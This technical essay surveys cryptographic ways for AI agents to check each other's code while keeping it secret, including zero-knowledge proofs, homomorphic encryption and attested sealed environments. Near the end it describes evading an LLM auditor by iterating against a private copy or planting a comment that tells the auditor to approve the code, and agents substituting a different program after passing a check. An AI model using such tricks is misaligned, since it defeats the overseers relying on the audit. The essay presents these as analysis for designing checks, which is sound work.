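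Suppose A's program is "cooperate on yes, defect on no". Let y mean that A receives a yes, and c that A cooperates. The program becomes two clauses, "c or not y" and "y or not c". B fears that A will receive a yes and defect, which is "y and not c". If y is true and c is false, A's first clause is false. No values satisfy both A's and B's formulas, so A's program can't defect after receiving a yes.

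Luo, Judson and colleagues (2022) built *ppSAT*, a solver that can answer such questions while both formulas stay secret. The parties agree only on what the variables mean. An ordinary solver assigns a variable's value when a clause leaves only one possibility. Otherwise it guesses, and undoes the guess if it leads to a contradiction. ppSAT runs these steps inside garbled circuits. Because their sequence would reveal a lot about the formulas, it performs every kind of step in every round, scans every clause each time, and keeps only the result it needs.

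The number of rounds still depends on the formulas, so it can leak information about them. The parties can prevent this by always running an agreed maximum number of rounds, or they can stop as soon as there is an answer and accept the leak.

In the one complete run that Luo and colleagues report, a formula with 1,000 variables and 1,000 clauses took about 50 minutes. For 232 formulas from genetics, they estimated the time by counting the rounds needed without encryption and multiplying by the measured time per round. The largest had about 900 variables and 10,000 clauses, and by this estimate only one of three guessing strategies could solve any formula of that size within 2.3 days. Kissat, an ordinary solver, took at most 0.02 seconds on 231 of the 232. Modern solvers can handle formulas with tens of millions of variables, including some from program verification.

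The gap has narrowed somewhat. *Towards Practical Privacy-Preserving SAT Solving* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) added clause learning, in which the solver records why a guess failed so that it doesn't repeat the mistake. The new solver succeeded on 84% of a varied set of standard problems called SATLIB, compared with 28% for ppSAT. Within 1,000 seconds, it solved 36% of the problems, while ppSAT solved 4%. Other researchers have begun to build on ppSAT. For example, *BlindMarket* (2026) uses it in a system for trading confidential chip designs.

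Like Yao's original protocol, ppSAT assumes semi-honest parties. If A is malicious, it could enter a formula that contradicts itself, such as "y and not y". No values would satisfy the combined formula, so A would pass every test.

### Proving the result of an analysis

If A is allowed to know the test, most of the work doesn't need encryption. A can analyze its own program at full speed, publish a commitment to the program, and give B a zero-knowledge proof that the committed program passed. *Coinductive Proofs of Regular Expression Equivalence in Zero Knowledge* (2025) describes this approach, in which the owner first constructs a proof of correctness offline and then convinces the other party that the proof is valid.

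Fang, Darais and colleagues (2021), in *Zero Knowledge Static Program Analysis*, applied the idea to tools that examine a program without running it. They proved the result of an analysis of the order in which a 2,000-line program's instructions can run. The proof took 29 minutes to produce, but it was 128 bytes long and took 1.4 milliseconds to check. They also proved the result of a taint analysis, which traces where data from a chosen source can end up, for a 12,800-line program. That proof took about 7 minutes to produce, but it was 282 kilobytes long and took 66 seconds to check.

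Very short proofs usually depend on a one-time setup, and anyone who kept the secret values used in it could forge proofs. The scheme for the larger program needs no such setup, which matters to agents that don't want to trust a third party.

Model checking examines every sequence of steps that a system could take. *Zero-Knowledge Model Checking* (Berrang, Giacobbe and colleagues, 2026) uses a certificate that assigns a number to each possible state of the system. Suppose A wants to prove that it can't retaliate forever. A chooses whole numbers so that no step raises the number and every act of retaliation lowers it. Since the number can't fall below 0, the retaliation must end. A publishes the numbers and proves in zero knowledge that its secret program never breaks this rule.

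The certificate can reveal secrets. If A starts in a state numbered 3, B learns that A will retaliate at most three times. Berrang and colleagues warn that in an extreme case the certificate or the specification could uniquely determine the whole system, and they leave open the problem of choosing safe ones.

The more general scheme handled about 4,000 states within two hours, but a program that stores a single 16-bit number can have 65,536 states. The other scheme reached about 2 million states, but it works only for programs whose conditions and updates use linear arithmetic.

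*Cheesecloth* (Cuéllar, Harris and colleagues, 2023) applies such proofs to a different task, letting an analyst show that a program has a vulnerability without revealing the details or the input that exploits it. If A published its code, B could prove that it had found a weakness and keep the details secret until they reached a deal.

Zero-knowledge proofs can also handle programs that differ only in a comment. In *Proving Circuit Functional Equivalence in Zero Knowledge* (2026), the owner of a secret circuit proves that it gives the same outputs as a public specification, even if the two are built differently. The protocol includes a separate proof that the formula for the secret circuit is satisfiable, so the owner can't pass the check by entering a contradictory formula. Two agents could agree on a public rule for when to cooperate, and each could prove that its program follows the rule.

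But an agent that proves its program fully equivalent to a public rule reveals everything about what it will do and can hide only how it computes its decisions. To keep its capitulation threshold secret, A would have to prove something weaker, such as that it cooperates whenever it receives a yes, without proving anything about what it does when threatened.

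## How can an agent's code be tested while it stays encrypted?

A zero-knowledge proof requires A to know which test it is passing. If B wants to keep its test secret, A can encrypt its source code with fully homomorphic encryption (FHE) and send it to B, who runs the test on the encrypted code without being able to read it. A garbled circuit can also hide a test, but the agents have to build a new one for every run. With FHE, B can run any number of tests on the same encrypted code.

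### Computing on encrypted bits

Cai, Karakostas and Wassyng (2018), in *Secure and trusted white-box verification*, define FHE by four algorithms:

1. Key generation produces a public key and a private key.
2. Encryption uses the public key to turn a bit into a ciphertext.
3. Evaluation takes the public key, a circuit and the ciphertexts of the circuit's inputs, and produces a ciphertext of its output.
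4. Decryption uses the private key to turn a ciphertext back into a bit.

For any circuit C and input x, the algorithms must (almost always) satisfy

Decrypt(Evaluate(C, Encrypt(x))) = C(x)

The result must also stay short however large the circuit is. Otherwise, evaluation could consist of attaching the circuit to the ciphertext and leaving A to decrypt its own code and run the circuit, which would show A the whole validator. Encryption must also be random, because if a 1 always produced the same ciphertext, B could work out A's code by encrypting a 0 and a 1 with the public key and comparing the results with each of A's ciphertexts.

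A toy scheme with small numbers shows how such computation is possible. A's private key is the odd number 1,001. To encrypt a bit, A adds it to a random multiple of 1,001 and a small random even number. Here are two encryptions of 1:

57 × 1,001 + 4 + 1 = 57,062

83 × 1,001 + 6 + 1 = 83,090

To decrypt, A divides by 1,001 and takes the remainder, which is odd for a 1 and even for a 0. The remainders here are 5 and 7. If B adds the two ciphertexts, the remainder is 12, which is even, so the sum decrypts to 0. If B multiplies them, the remainder is 35, which is odd, so the product decrypts to 1. Addition acts as an XOR gate and multiplication as an AND gate, and B needs no key for either. Adding 1 to a ciphertext flips its bit. These operations are enough to build any circuit. If A also publishes a list of encryptions of 0, anyone can encrypt a bit by adding it to the sum of a random selection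 from the list.

The remainder is called noise. It hides the bit, but it grows with every operation. Suppose B multiplies two ciphertexts that each have a remainder of 35. The noise becomes 1,225, which is more than the key, so A finds a remainder of 224 and reads a 0 instead of the correct 1. A larger key allows more operations before this happens, but doesn't prevent it.

Craig Gentry found a general solution in 2009, called bootstrapping. A gives B an encrypted copy of the private key. When a ciphertext becomes too noisy, B uses the encrypted key to run the decryption algorithm on it as a circuit. The output is a new ciphertext of the same bit, so B never sees the bit itself. *Privacy-Aware White and Black List Searching for Fraud Analysis* (2025) describes this step as removing the noise before the real private key decrypts the result. The new noise comes only from running the decryption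 circuit, so it doesn't depend on how noisy the old ciphertext was. If that leaves room for at least one more operation, B can continue computing indefinitely.

Bootstrapping takes most of the computing time. *MatcHEd*, by Shokri, Gouert and Tsoutsos, notes that some schemes do it at every gate. It also notes that whoever runs the computation can't use encrypted data to decide what to do next. A validator under FHE therefore has to compute both branches of every choice, as a garbled circuit does. The number of ciphertexts also reveals the length of A's code, so A should pad it to an agreed length.

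### A verdict that A can read but not forge

The validator's output is encrypted with A's key. B can't read it, and if B simply asked A for the answer, A could lie. B can prevent this by having the validator sign its verdict:

1. A encrypts its source code with its own public key and sends B the ciphertexts and the public key.
2. B evaluates a program that tests the code, produces a 0 or a 1, and signs it with B's private signing key. The signed verdict is still encrypted with A's key, so B sends it to A.
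3. A decrypts it and checks the format. It should be a single bit with a signature and not, for example, a copy of A's source code. If the format is right, A returns the decrypted message to B.
4. B checks the signature.

A can't sign on B's behalf, so a signed 1 must have come from B's validator. A can refuse to return a 0, but B can treat silence as a failure. B's signing key stays on B's machine, whereas in the design by Chaki and colleagues, the customer had to leave its key in a box at the supplier's site. To check each other, the agents run the exchange twice, swapping roles the second time.

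### A two-bit program

Suppose A's whole program is two bits. The first is its reply to a cooperator and the second its reply to a defector, with 1 for "cooperate" and 0 for "defect". B wants a partner that reciprocates, so its validator computes "first and not second":

| A's program | Reply to a cooperator | Reply to a defector | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | Cooperate | Cooperate | 0 |
| 10 | Cooperate | Defect | 1 |
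| 01 | Defect | Cooperate | 0 |
| 00 | Defect | Defect | 0 |

A's program is 10. In the toy scheme, A encrypts the 1 as 57,062 and the 0 as 31 × 1,001 + 8 = 31,039. B adds 1 to the second ciphertext to flip its bit, then multiplies:

57,062 × 31,040 = 1,771,204,480

The remainder after division by 1,001 is 45. That is odd, so the encrypted verdict is 1.

Computing a digital signature under encryption would take a far larger circuit than this test. B can use two secret tokens instead, say 17 for "no" and 42 for "yes". Before A sends its code, B sends the hashes of both tokens in random order. In binary, 17 is 010001 and 42 is 101010. If v is the verdict, the validator can output the right token as six bits:

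v, not v, v, 0, v, not v

When v is 1, this gives 101010 (42), and when v is 0, 010001 (17). A decrypts the six bits, gets 42, and checks that the hash of 42 is one of the two that B sent. A returns 42, and B knows that A's program passed. If the program had failed, A would have received 17 and couldn't have worked out 42 from its hash. With numbers this small, A could find both tokens by hashing everything from 0 to 63, so real tokens must be long and random.

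Tokens also protect A better than a signature does. Many signature schemes use random numbers, and Chaki and colleagues worried that a dishonest server could hide source code in them. B's validator could hide A's capitulation threshold this way, and A would see only a bit with a valid signature. With tokens, A can confirm that B will receive one of two values that B fixed in advance. B could get around this only by finding several tokens with the same hash, which a good hash function prevents.

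But if the output matches neither hash, A returns nothing, and B also learns from this third outcome. B could deliberately design its validator to cause this outcome, so one run can reveal as much as the three-way report from a safe, about 1.6 bits.

### Is the exchange a zero-knowledge proof?

As with such a proof, B can't use a record of the exchange to convince anyone else that A passed, because B knows both tokens and could have written the record itself.

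The exchange is a secure two-party computation with a one-bit output. A's input is its code, B's input is its validator, and the output is what the validator returns. It isn't a zero-knowledge proof, because such a proof establishes a particular statement and A doesn't make one. B chooses a yes-or-no question about A's code, doesn't tell A what it is, and learns the answer. A simulator could fake A's part of the exchange only if it were given that answer first. An agent that mistook the exchange for a zero-knowledge proof would believe it had revealed only its willingness to cooperate, when it had revealed one bit of information about its code and B had chosen which bit.

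### How A could cheat

FHE hides A's code from B, but it doesn't automatically hide B's validator from A. In the toy example, A knows its own ciphertexts, so it can divide B's result by the first one, 57,062. This gives 31,040, which is A's second ciphertext plus 1, so A learns that the test was "first and not second".

The six ciphertexts of the token reveal even more. If B sends them as they are, the first, third and fifth are identical, the second and sixth are larger by 1, and the fourth is a plain 0. A can see how each digit depends on the verdict and work out both tokens, so A could return 42 even if its program failed. To protect both the verdict and its secret test, B needs circuit privacy, which means that the result reveals nothing about the program B ran beyond its output.

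Results in real FHE schemes are harder to analyze, but A holds the private key and can measure their noise, which depends on the operations B performed. A common defense is for B to add a fresh encryption of 0 whose random noise is far larger than any the validator could have produced. This hides the original noise. The toy key of 1,001 is too small for this defense because that much noise would also destroy the answer, so real schemes need parameters large enough to tolerate it.

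Circuit privacy often assumes that A has made its keys and ciphertexts honestly. Suppose the scheme encrypts whole numbers, x and y are A's two bits, and B computes the token as

17 + 25 × x × (1 − y)

This gives 42 for the program 10 and 17 for the others. If A enters 1,000 for x and 0 for y, the result is 25,017. A can read off the 25 and the 17 and add them to get 42. B would probably send a long token in several pieces, but A could use the same trick on each piece. A can rule this out by proving in zero knowledge that it generated its keys correctly and that every ciphertext contains a 0 or a 1. B could also choose a scheme whose circuit privacy holds even for malformed keys.

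If A knows the test, it can cheat more easily by encrypting a program that passes and then running a different one. Stealing the token is worth the effort if A doesn't know the test, or if B can check that A runs the program it encrypted.

B also has to guard against reused verdicts. Suppose A passes on Monday, keeps the signed "yes" and then changes its code. If B checks again on Friday, A could ignore the new result and send Monday's. To prevent this, B can include a fresh random session number in each signed verdict or choose new tokens for each run. The number or tokens must also differ for each agent that B checks, or A could give its "yes" to another agent.

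### How B could cheat

A can't tell which validator B ran. B could replace its validator with one that tests whether A would give in to a threat of 1,000 units, and A would decrypt one of the two tokens and return it as usual. The format check limits how much B learns from each run, but not what B learns about.

B can't answer further questions without A's help. Once A has returned a "yes", B knows what one of its ciphertexts contains. Running the threat test on the encrypted code and comparing the result with that ciphertext wouldn't reliably reveal the answer, because two ciphertexts of the same bit almost never match. For example, 57,062 and 83,090 both encrypt 1. B has to send the new result to A, and A can refuse to decrypt more than one result.

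A stronger remedy is to agree on a public validator and have B prove that it ran that validator and no other. Schemes that support this are called verifiable FHE.

One approach is to hide test values among the encrypted data. *Verifiable Encodings for Secure Homomorphic Analytics* (Chatel, Knabenhans and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with eight slots, which A could adapt. A would put copies of its code in four slots and inputs with known answers in the other four. B would have to run the validator on all eight without knowing which are which. A would then decrypt the results and check that the four known answers are right and that the four copies agree. To change the verdict unnoticed, B would have to alter the results for all four copies and none of the others. There are 70 ways to choose four slots from eight, so a blind guess would have a 1 in 70 chance of success, and more slots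 would lower that chance.

Chatel and colleagues built this and a more compact method into a software library called VERITAS. In their tests, the overhead was less than three times the computation that ordinary homomorphic encryption needs. But they assume that the server never learns a decrypted result or whether the check succeeded. In the agents' protocol, B learns both from A's reply. A could limit the damage by using new keys and new positions for every run and answering only once.

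The method also works poorly for one-bit verdicts, because two different validators may give the same answers on A's test inputs by chance. *Cryptanalysis on Lightweight Verifiable Homomorphic Encryption* (2025) later described attacks on lightweight schemes of this kind, so A shouldn't assume that hidden test values will expose a determined cheat.

Alternatively, B can attach a cryptographic proof that it carried out every step of the evaluation correctly. *Northstar* (2026) reports that an earlier general-purpose system took nearly half an hour to prove a single bootstrapping operation. At that speed, proving a validator with only 1,000 gates would take about three weeks if the scheme bootstraps at every gate. Newer methods are faster by some measures, but *Northstar* notes that some of them don't support bootstrapping.

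If the validator is public, there is also much less reason to use FHE, because A could instead supply a zero-knowledge proof like those of Fang and colleagues. Having B run the test under encryption helps only if part of the test is secret.

Keeping part of the test secret is useful because A can tailor its code to pass a test it knows. A secret test prevents this, but it could include questions about A's threshold.

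As a compromise, the agents could publish a long list of tests that A accepts as harmless. B secretly picks one and proves in zero knowledge that the test it ran is on the list. A doesn't know which test to prepare for, and the list keeps B from asking about threats. But someone has to write a list long enough that A can't prepare for all of it, and B still needs the proof, which takes a lot of computation.

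### Testing an encrypted design part by part

Cai and colleagues let the developer of a secret program see every test input, but in return the tester learns much more than one bit. In their example, a car manufacturer wants to test a component from a subcontractor that won't reveal its design. The specification is public, and so is a diagram of which parts of the design pass values to which others, but the contents of the parts and the values themselves stay secret. Unlike Chaki and colleagues, they use no shared server.

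Each part of the design is a table whose rows contain a condition and a calculation to perform if the condition holds. The subcontractor splits the tables into single rows and encrypts a description of each. The manufacturer can't read these descriptions, but it can run them with a universal circuit, which is a public circuit that can carry out a secret one. The manufacturer follows the diagram from part to part, using each encrypted output as the next input.

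The subcontractor decrypts the final output of each test. For intermediate values, it reveals only whether the row's condition held. The manufacturer therefore learns which path a test took through the design and can ask for an input that leads down a particular path. With an ordinary black-box test, it would see only inputs and outputs and might never reach some of the rows.

The manufacturer could cheat by presenting a secret intermediate value as a new test input, which would help it learn about that value. To stop this, the subcontractor encrypts all the test inputs itself and keeps a record of them.

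The subcontractor could also cheat by decrypting a wrong output and reporting the right one. To detect this, the manufacturer picks a secret key for an ordinary cipher and applies the cipher to the still-encrypted output, which adds an inner layer of encryption. The subcontractor removes the outer layer and sees only the manufacturer's ciphertext, which it can't read or usefully change. The manufacturer then removes the inner layer and compares the result with what the subcontractor reported.

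This check creates a new risk, because the manufacturer could disguise something else, such as part of the encrypted design, and have the subcontractor decrypt it. With a commitment protocol, the subcontractor releases the decrypted value only after confirming that the manufacturer encrypted the right one.

The record of all the messages serves as a public certificate. Anyone can later repeat the manufacturer's calculations on the encrypted design and check that both sides followed the rules. The earlier token exchange produces no such certificate, because B could have written its record alone.

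If two agents used this method, A would see each situation that B wanted to test and could refuse any that involved a threat. However, B would learn A's reply in every situation it tested, rather than a single verdict on all of them. Cai and colleagues also warn that the diagram can reveal secrets. If A had built its program around a published component, B might recognize it from its shape in the diagram. They prove that their protocol is secure but leave its efficiency as an open problem.

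### Finding out whether to share data

Agents may want to test whether cooperation would be worthwhile before they reveal anything. *Practical, Private Assurance of the Value of Collaboration via Fully Homomorphic Encryption* (Asghar, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes a protocol for this, using the example of two antivirus companies. Company 1 trains a neural network to recognize types of malware. Company 2 claims that its data would make the network more accurate. The malware samples are widely available, but experts labeled each one by hand, and company 2 doesn't want to give away its labels before there is a contract.

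Company 2 could encrypt its labels and let company 1 do all the training under encryption, but this would be very slow. Asghar and colleagues encrypt only the step that needs the labels. For each batch of samples, the companies proceed as follows:

1. Company 1 runs its network on the samples without encryption, because the samples aren't secret.
2. To adjust the network, it has to compare the network's answers with the correct labels. It does this on the encrypted labels and gets an encrypted correction.
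3. It adds random noise that company 2 has supplied in encrypted form, and a random number of its own as a mask.
4. Company 2 decrypts the result and sends it back. The mask prevents it from learning about the network.
5. Company 1 subtracts its mask, applies the noisy correction and continues without encryption.

This noise, which is separate from the noise inside FHE ciphertexts, is meant to make the corrections nearly the same whatever any single label is, a guarantee called differential privacy. It also gives company 2 a bargaining advantage, because company 2 can adjust the amount of noise so that company 1 sees a real improvement but gets the full improvement only after the contract.

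The table shows the accuracy for settings that achieve this, and the total time for a small network:

| Data | Company 1's data alone | Both, with the protocol | Both, without secrecy | Time with the protocol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris (150 records) | 72.9% | 78.2% | 84.7% | 1 hour 10 minutes |
| Abrupto (10,000 records) | 84.0% | 88.5% | 90.8% | 2 days 1 hour |
| Drebin (16,680 records) | 85.7% | 91.7% | 94.7% | 3 days 11 hours |

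Without encryption, the researchers' own program took less than a second on Iris and about 10 minutes on Drebin, which contains real Android malware. The protocol spends most of its time encrypting noise, which company 2 can do in advance, and this would leave about 11 minutes for Iris and 23 hours for Drebin. Asghar and colleagues also claim 150 seconds for Iris with prepared noise, but their results table doesn't support that figure. They estimate that an earlier system that trained entirely under encryption would need at least three hours on a dataset about the size of Iris.

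Company 2 could have avoided encryption by replacing some labels with random ones and handing over the whole dataset. In the tests on Iris, at one privacy setting, this method reached 62.4% accuracy, compared with 85.1% for the protocol, and did worse than using company 1's data alone.

The protocol assumes semi-honest parties. A malicious company 1 could misstate how many samples in a batch came from company 2, and so receive less noise than it should. A gain in accuracy also doesn't prove that company 2's labels are good. If company 1's own data contains too few examples of one type, even labels chosen without any expertise can raise accuracy. Asghar and colleagues show that such labels shouldn't help on average if company 1 tests on a balanced set and a further condition holds. Their experiments suggest this condition holds when company 1's own data is representative.

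### When both programs are secret

A validator may need to examine both agents' programs together, for example to find out whether they would cooperate. B could write its own program into the validator and use the earlier exchange, with circuit privacy to hide B's program. But A would hold the only private key, and B would run the validator where A couldn't check it.

With threshold FHE, the two agents share the private key, so neither can decrypt anything alone:

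1. A and B each choose a secret key share. They combine information derived from the shares into one public key, without revealing the shares.
2. Both encrypt their programs with the public key and exchange the ciphertexts.
3. Each runs the agreed public validator on the encrypted programs, and they compare the encrypted results.
4. Each applies its key share to the result and sends the other the outcome, called a partial decryption. The two partial decryptions together reveal the verdict.

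The third step solves the substituted-test problem without a computationally heavy proof. B holds A's encrypted program and can run any test on it, but B can't read the result without A's key share. A applies its share only to a result it has computed itself. Evaluation is deterministic, so both agents get the same result if they run the same validator on the same ciphertexts.

A small example shows how the shares work. The scheme resembles the one that Asghar and colleagues used. All the arithmetic is modulo 1,000, meaning that only the last three digits count, and 500 stands for a 1 and 0 for a 0. A's share is 7 and B's is 12, so the full key is 19. To encrypt a 1, the sender picks a random number, here 31, and computes

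31 × 19 + 500 + 3 = 1,092

where 3 is noise. The ciphertext is the pair (31, 92). A real sender would use the public key and wouldn't know the 19.

To decrypt, A multiplies 31 by its share and adds a little noise, which gives 31 × 7 + 2 = 219. B does the same and gets 31 × 12 − 1 = 371. Subtracting both from 92 gives −498, or 502 modulo 1,000. That is close to 500, so the bit is 1.

A adds noise because B also knows the 31. Without noise, A would send 217, and B could divide by 31 to find A's share. B could still guess the share in this tiny example, but a real key is a long list of numbers (630 in the version that Asghar and colleagues used), which makes recovering a share from noisy results infeasible.

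A malicious B could send 871 instead of 371. A would then calculate 2, which is close to 0, and read a "no", while B would use the correct value and read the true verdict. Each agent therefore has to prove in zero knowledge that it computed its partial decryption correctly. Even with these proofs, the agent that first receives the other's partial decryption can read the verdict and leave without sending its own.

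Threshold FHE also requires the validator to be public, so A can tailor its program to the test. B could encrypt a secret test and enter it as data for a universal circuit, but A would again be unable to see what its program was being tested for.

In multi-key FHE, each agent encrypts its program with its own public key, so the agents don't need to create a key together. The evaluation combines ciphertexts made with different keys. Decrypting the result takes both private keys and works much as it does in threshold FHE. An agent could encrypt its program once and let future partners test it against their own. However, multi-key FHE usually takes more computation than threshold FHE, and in many schemes the ciphertexts grow with the number of keys. Reusing one encrypted program also increases the risk from a stolen key, because every partner keeps a copy of the program and anyone with the agent's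 private key could decrypt any of those copies.

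## What does a passed check show about how the agent will act?

Even if A's program passes B's check and neither agent learns the other's secrets, B can't be sure how A will act. The validator may have misjudged the program, or A may later run a different one. Neither encryption nor a sealed processor rules out these problems on its own.

### What a validator can decide

Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice proved in his 1951 doctoral dissertation, limits every validator. The theorem covers properties of a program's behavior rather than its text, such as whether it cooperates on receiving a yes. If some programs have such a property and others don't, no procedure can decide correctly for every program whether it has the property.

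To see why, suppose a perfect validator for this property existed. A could write a program that contains a copy of the validator and, on receiving a yes, runs the copy on its own code. The program then defects if the result is that it will cooperate, and cooperates if the result is that it won't. The validator is wrong either way, so it can't be perfect.

The theorem doesn't rule out more limited validators. The agents could agree to count a program as defecting if it hasn't acted after a million steps. The validator can then run A's program for a million steps with "yes" as its input and see what it does. The self-contradicting program no longer defeats the validator, because it would run out of steps before its copy of the validator finished.

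B may want to know something about all of A's responses, for example that A never sends a threat, whatever messages it receives. There are too many possible messages to try them all. A conservative analysis examines the code instead and returns either "yes" or "don't know". Every "yes" is correct, but some harmless programs get a "don't know". Alternatively, A can find a proof itself and supply it with the program, so that the validator only has to check the proof. Fang and colleagues showed that this can be done even in zero knowledge.

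To pass, A has to write its program so that others can verify it. An honest agent with tangled code may fail.

### Proving and simulating

The task is harder if each agent decides by examining the other, which brings back the circular dependency that Tennenholtz's program avoids. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) studies programs that search for proofs about each other. A cautious program, like those of Barasz and colleagues, defects unless it finds a proof that the other program will cooperate, while a trusting program cooperates unless it finds a proof that the other will defect. Both stop searching after trying every possible proof of up to k characters.

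Two copies of the cautious program cooperate with each other if k is large enough, but two copies of the trusting program defect, even though that program sounds friendlier. When asked about the cautious case, about 95% of roughly 100 computer science graduate students and faculty guessed that the programs would defect.

Two cautious programs will both cooperate, although most people expect their search for a proof to go round in circles and find nothing. This follows from a result in logic called Löb's theorem. By this theorem, a proof system that can prove "if this claim has a proof, then it is true" can also prove the claim itself. For two cautious programs, let the claim be "both cooperate". If this claim had a short enough proof, both programs would find it and cooperate, which would make the claim true. A version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length then guarantees that such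 a proof exists. The same reasoning applied to the claim "both defect" shows that two trusting programs will both defect.

The cautious program also never cooperates with a program that defects, as long as its proof system is sound. The trusting program, with k set to 10, cooperates even with a program that always defects, because the proof of that defection takes more than 10 characters. An opponent could exploit the trusting program by making its own code hard to analyze. Doing so against the cautious program would hurt only the opponent, because the cautious program defects when it can't prove that its opponent will cooperate.

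Searching for a proof by trying every string of characters takes time that grows exponentially with the length of the proof. Critch and colleagues point out that if both programs try a proof of mutual cooperation first, they can finish in a fraction of a second. But the details of that proof depend on how each program is written, and their paper leaves building such programs for an ordinary computer as an open problem.

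B could also simulate A's program and copy its action. If A's program does the same, each simulation starts another and none ever finishes. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* describes a program that avoids this by cooperating without running a simulation with a small probability ε, and otherwise simulating the other program and copying its action. If ε is 0.1, a chain of simulations between two such programs ends after 10 runs on average. The last program in the chain cooperates, and all the others copy it.

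With the payoffs used earlier, an opponent that always defects gets 3 one time in ten and 1 otherwise, for an average of 1.2, compared with 2 for cooperating. It also can't cooperate only in the test, because the simulated copy receives the same input as the real one.

Simulation works less well with more players. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) explains that if each program has to simulate two others, each simulation starts an average of 2 − 2ε new ones. If ε is 0.1, the average is 1.8, so the simulations multiply instead of dying out. Even with two players, an encrypted computation would need a fixed maximum length, because stopping early would reveal information. With the same ε and a maximum of 50 runs, about one chain of simulations in 200 would still be unfinished.

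Two developers' programs can cooperate even if the developers choose different methods. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* proves that the cautious program and the simulating program cooperate with each other. But neither cooperates with Tennenholtz's program, which accepts only exact copies.

The one-bit verdict described earlier avoids the circularity. Each program takes the verdict as an input, so the validator only has to check whether A's program cooperates when the verdict is yes, and this check requires no information about B's program.

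### Language models as validators

Few programs come with a proof, but a language model could read A's code and predict what it will do. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) tested this with SPARC, a benchmark of 239 human-written programs that play the Prisoner's Dilemma over many rounds. The model reads a program and predicts whether it will cooperate in all 10 rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The researchers found the correct answers by running the programs.

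They also disguised the code, in case the models relied on descriptive names and comments. In the masked version, they removed the comments and replaced the name of each strategy. In the obfuscated version, they replaced every name in the code with a meaningless string. Neither change affects what a program does. The table shows the accuracy of five models, with the three that weren't built as reasoning models told to reason step by step:

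| Model | Original code | Masked | Obfuscated |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 87.6% | 88.0% | 84.2% |
| Kimi K2 | 86.7% | 85.9% | 83.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 85.1% | 85.1% | 83.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 82.6% | 84.2% | 83.4% |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 82.2% | 78.8% | 68.9% |

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner conclude that disguising the code had only a minor effect. That is true of the strongest models, but GPT-4.1 Nano's accuracy fell by more than 13 percentage points. The models were also less accurate on programs that make random choices.

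All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones would probably score higher. But the test was easier than the one B faces. Anyone could have answered the test's question by running the program for 10 rounds, and the programs weren't written to mislead a reader. In a separate experiment, the researchers had copies of Kimi K2 write programs to play against each other, and each copy could read its opponent's previous code. The copies told to use deception wrote feints into their programs but didn't score substantially more than their opponents. This is weak evidence that deception is difficult, since every player was the same model.

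A fairly accurate validator can still be a poor guide to how a program will act if few programs are cooperative. Suppose 100 programs out of 1,000 would cooperate, and the validator correctly classifies 88% of both cooperators and defectors. It passes 88 cooperators and 108 defectors, so only 45% of the programs that pass will cooperate. If B cooperates with every program that passes, it gets 2 from each cooperator and 0 from each defector. That averages 0.9, which is less than the 1 it would get from mutual defection.

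### Why weights are harder to judge than code

In SPARC, the models read ordinary programs. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) explains why another agent can't read a neural network in the same way. A network's weights are millions of numbers without the conditions and steps that a reader can follow in written code, and very different sets of weights can produce the same behavior. Feeding one network's weights into another takes a prohibitive amount of computation, and it isn't clear how the second network should interpret them. Rice's theorem doesn't apply to a network that reads inputs of limited length and always stops after a fixed number of steps, but ruling out even one bad response may still be infeasible because there are too many inputs to try.

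Lin and colleagues propose having a language model write each agent's strategy as a program that other agents can read. They tested this on simple coordination games and on a task in which agents forage together on a grid. An agent built on a neural network could likewise write a short program for one encounter and submit that instead of its weights, which would also keep most of its secrets out of the check. But the result of the check is useful only if the program, rather than the network, then makes the decision.

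### Is the checked program the one that acts?

In Tennenholtz's game, the computer that lets the programs read each other also runs them. Two agents on their own machines have no such shared computer, so A can submit a cooperative program, get a "yes" and then run something else. With fully homomorphic encryption, B's tokens show that some encrypted program passed. The hash in a sealed environment's verdict shows which program passed, but neither method's result shows what A runs afterwards. The problem extends beyond agents that keep their code secret. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) note in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* that organizations often claim to run one program when others suspect them of running a different one.

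The simplest remedy is for the sealed environment to check both programs, run them and carry out their decisions. This suits decisions that the environment can carry out itself, such as signing a contract or releasing a payment. The agents can write negotiating programs for the occasion, so their own code never has to enter the environment.

If A has to keep acting for days, it could run in a TEE of its own. B then needs evidence that this TEE contains the program that passed:

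1. The verdict includes a hash of A's code joined to a long random number.
2. A starts a TEE with a public loading program and gives it the code and the random number.
3. The loading program computes the hash, creates a signing key for A's program and starts the program. It includes both the hash and the public key in the data that the attestation report covers.
4. B confirms that the hash matches the one in the verdict. From then on, it accepts only messages signed with that key.

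Without the signatures, A could leave the approved program idle in its TEE and let another program deal with B. Attestation shows that a program is running, but it can't rule out others running elsewhere. The signatures tie A's promises and payments to the approved program, but they don't cover actions that need no signature, so A's other program could still attack B's servers.

The validator could be a language model. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) describes a related design called attestable audits, which lets users confirm that the model they are talking to has passed a security audit. For A and B, the sealed environment would contain an auditor model and instructions that both agents have approved. The model would read A's code, and the environment would sign the model's one-bit answer together with the hash of the code.

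B would learn that this auditor, with these instructions, approved this code, but not that the auditor was right. A could test versions of its program on its own copy of the auditor until one passed, or add a code comment instructing the auditor to approve it. Removing comments and scrambling names may partly defend against this, since doing so lowered o4-mini's SPARC score by only about 3 points. However, an AI agent's code often includes written instructions to a language model, and the environment can't remove those without changing what the agent does.

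### Agents made of many parts

A hash that covers only A's program could miss much of what determines A's behavior. An AI agent may combine a program, a language model, small files that adapt the model to a task, and written instructions, often from different suppliers. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025) describes Omega, a system that gives an agent a single attested identity covering all of these, along with the policy that limits what the agent may do. Omega runs on AMD processors with SEV-SNP and on NVIDIA's H100 graphics processors.

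A user of Omega checks the hardware and the platform's own software only once, because attesting every part again for each action would be slow. Each later result comes with a shorter report that covers the agent's components, the input and the result. Many agents share one sealed virtual machine, partly because each new machine takes about 18 seconds to start. The agents run with lower privileges than the platform, so they can't access one another's memory or the network.

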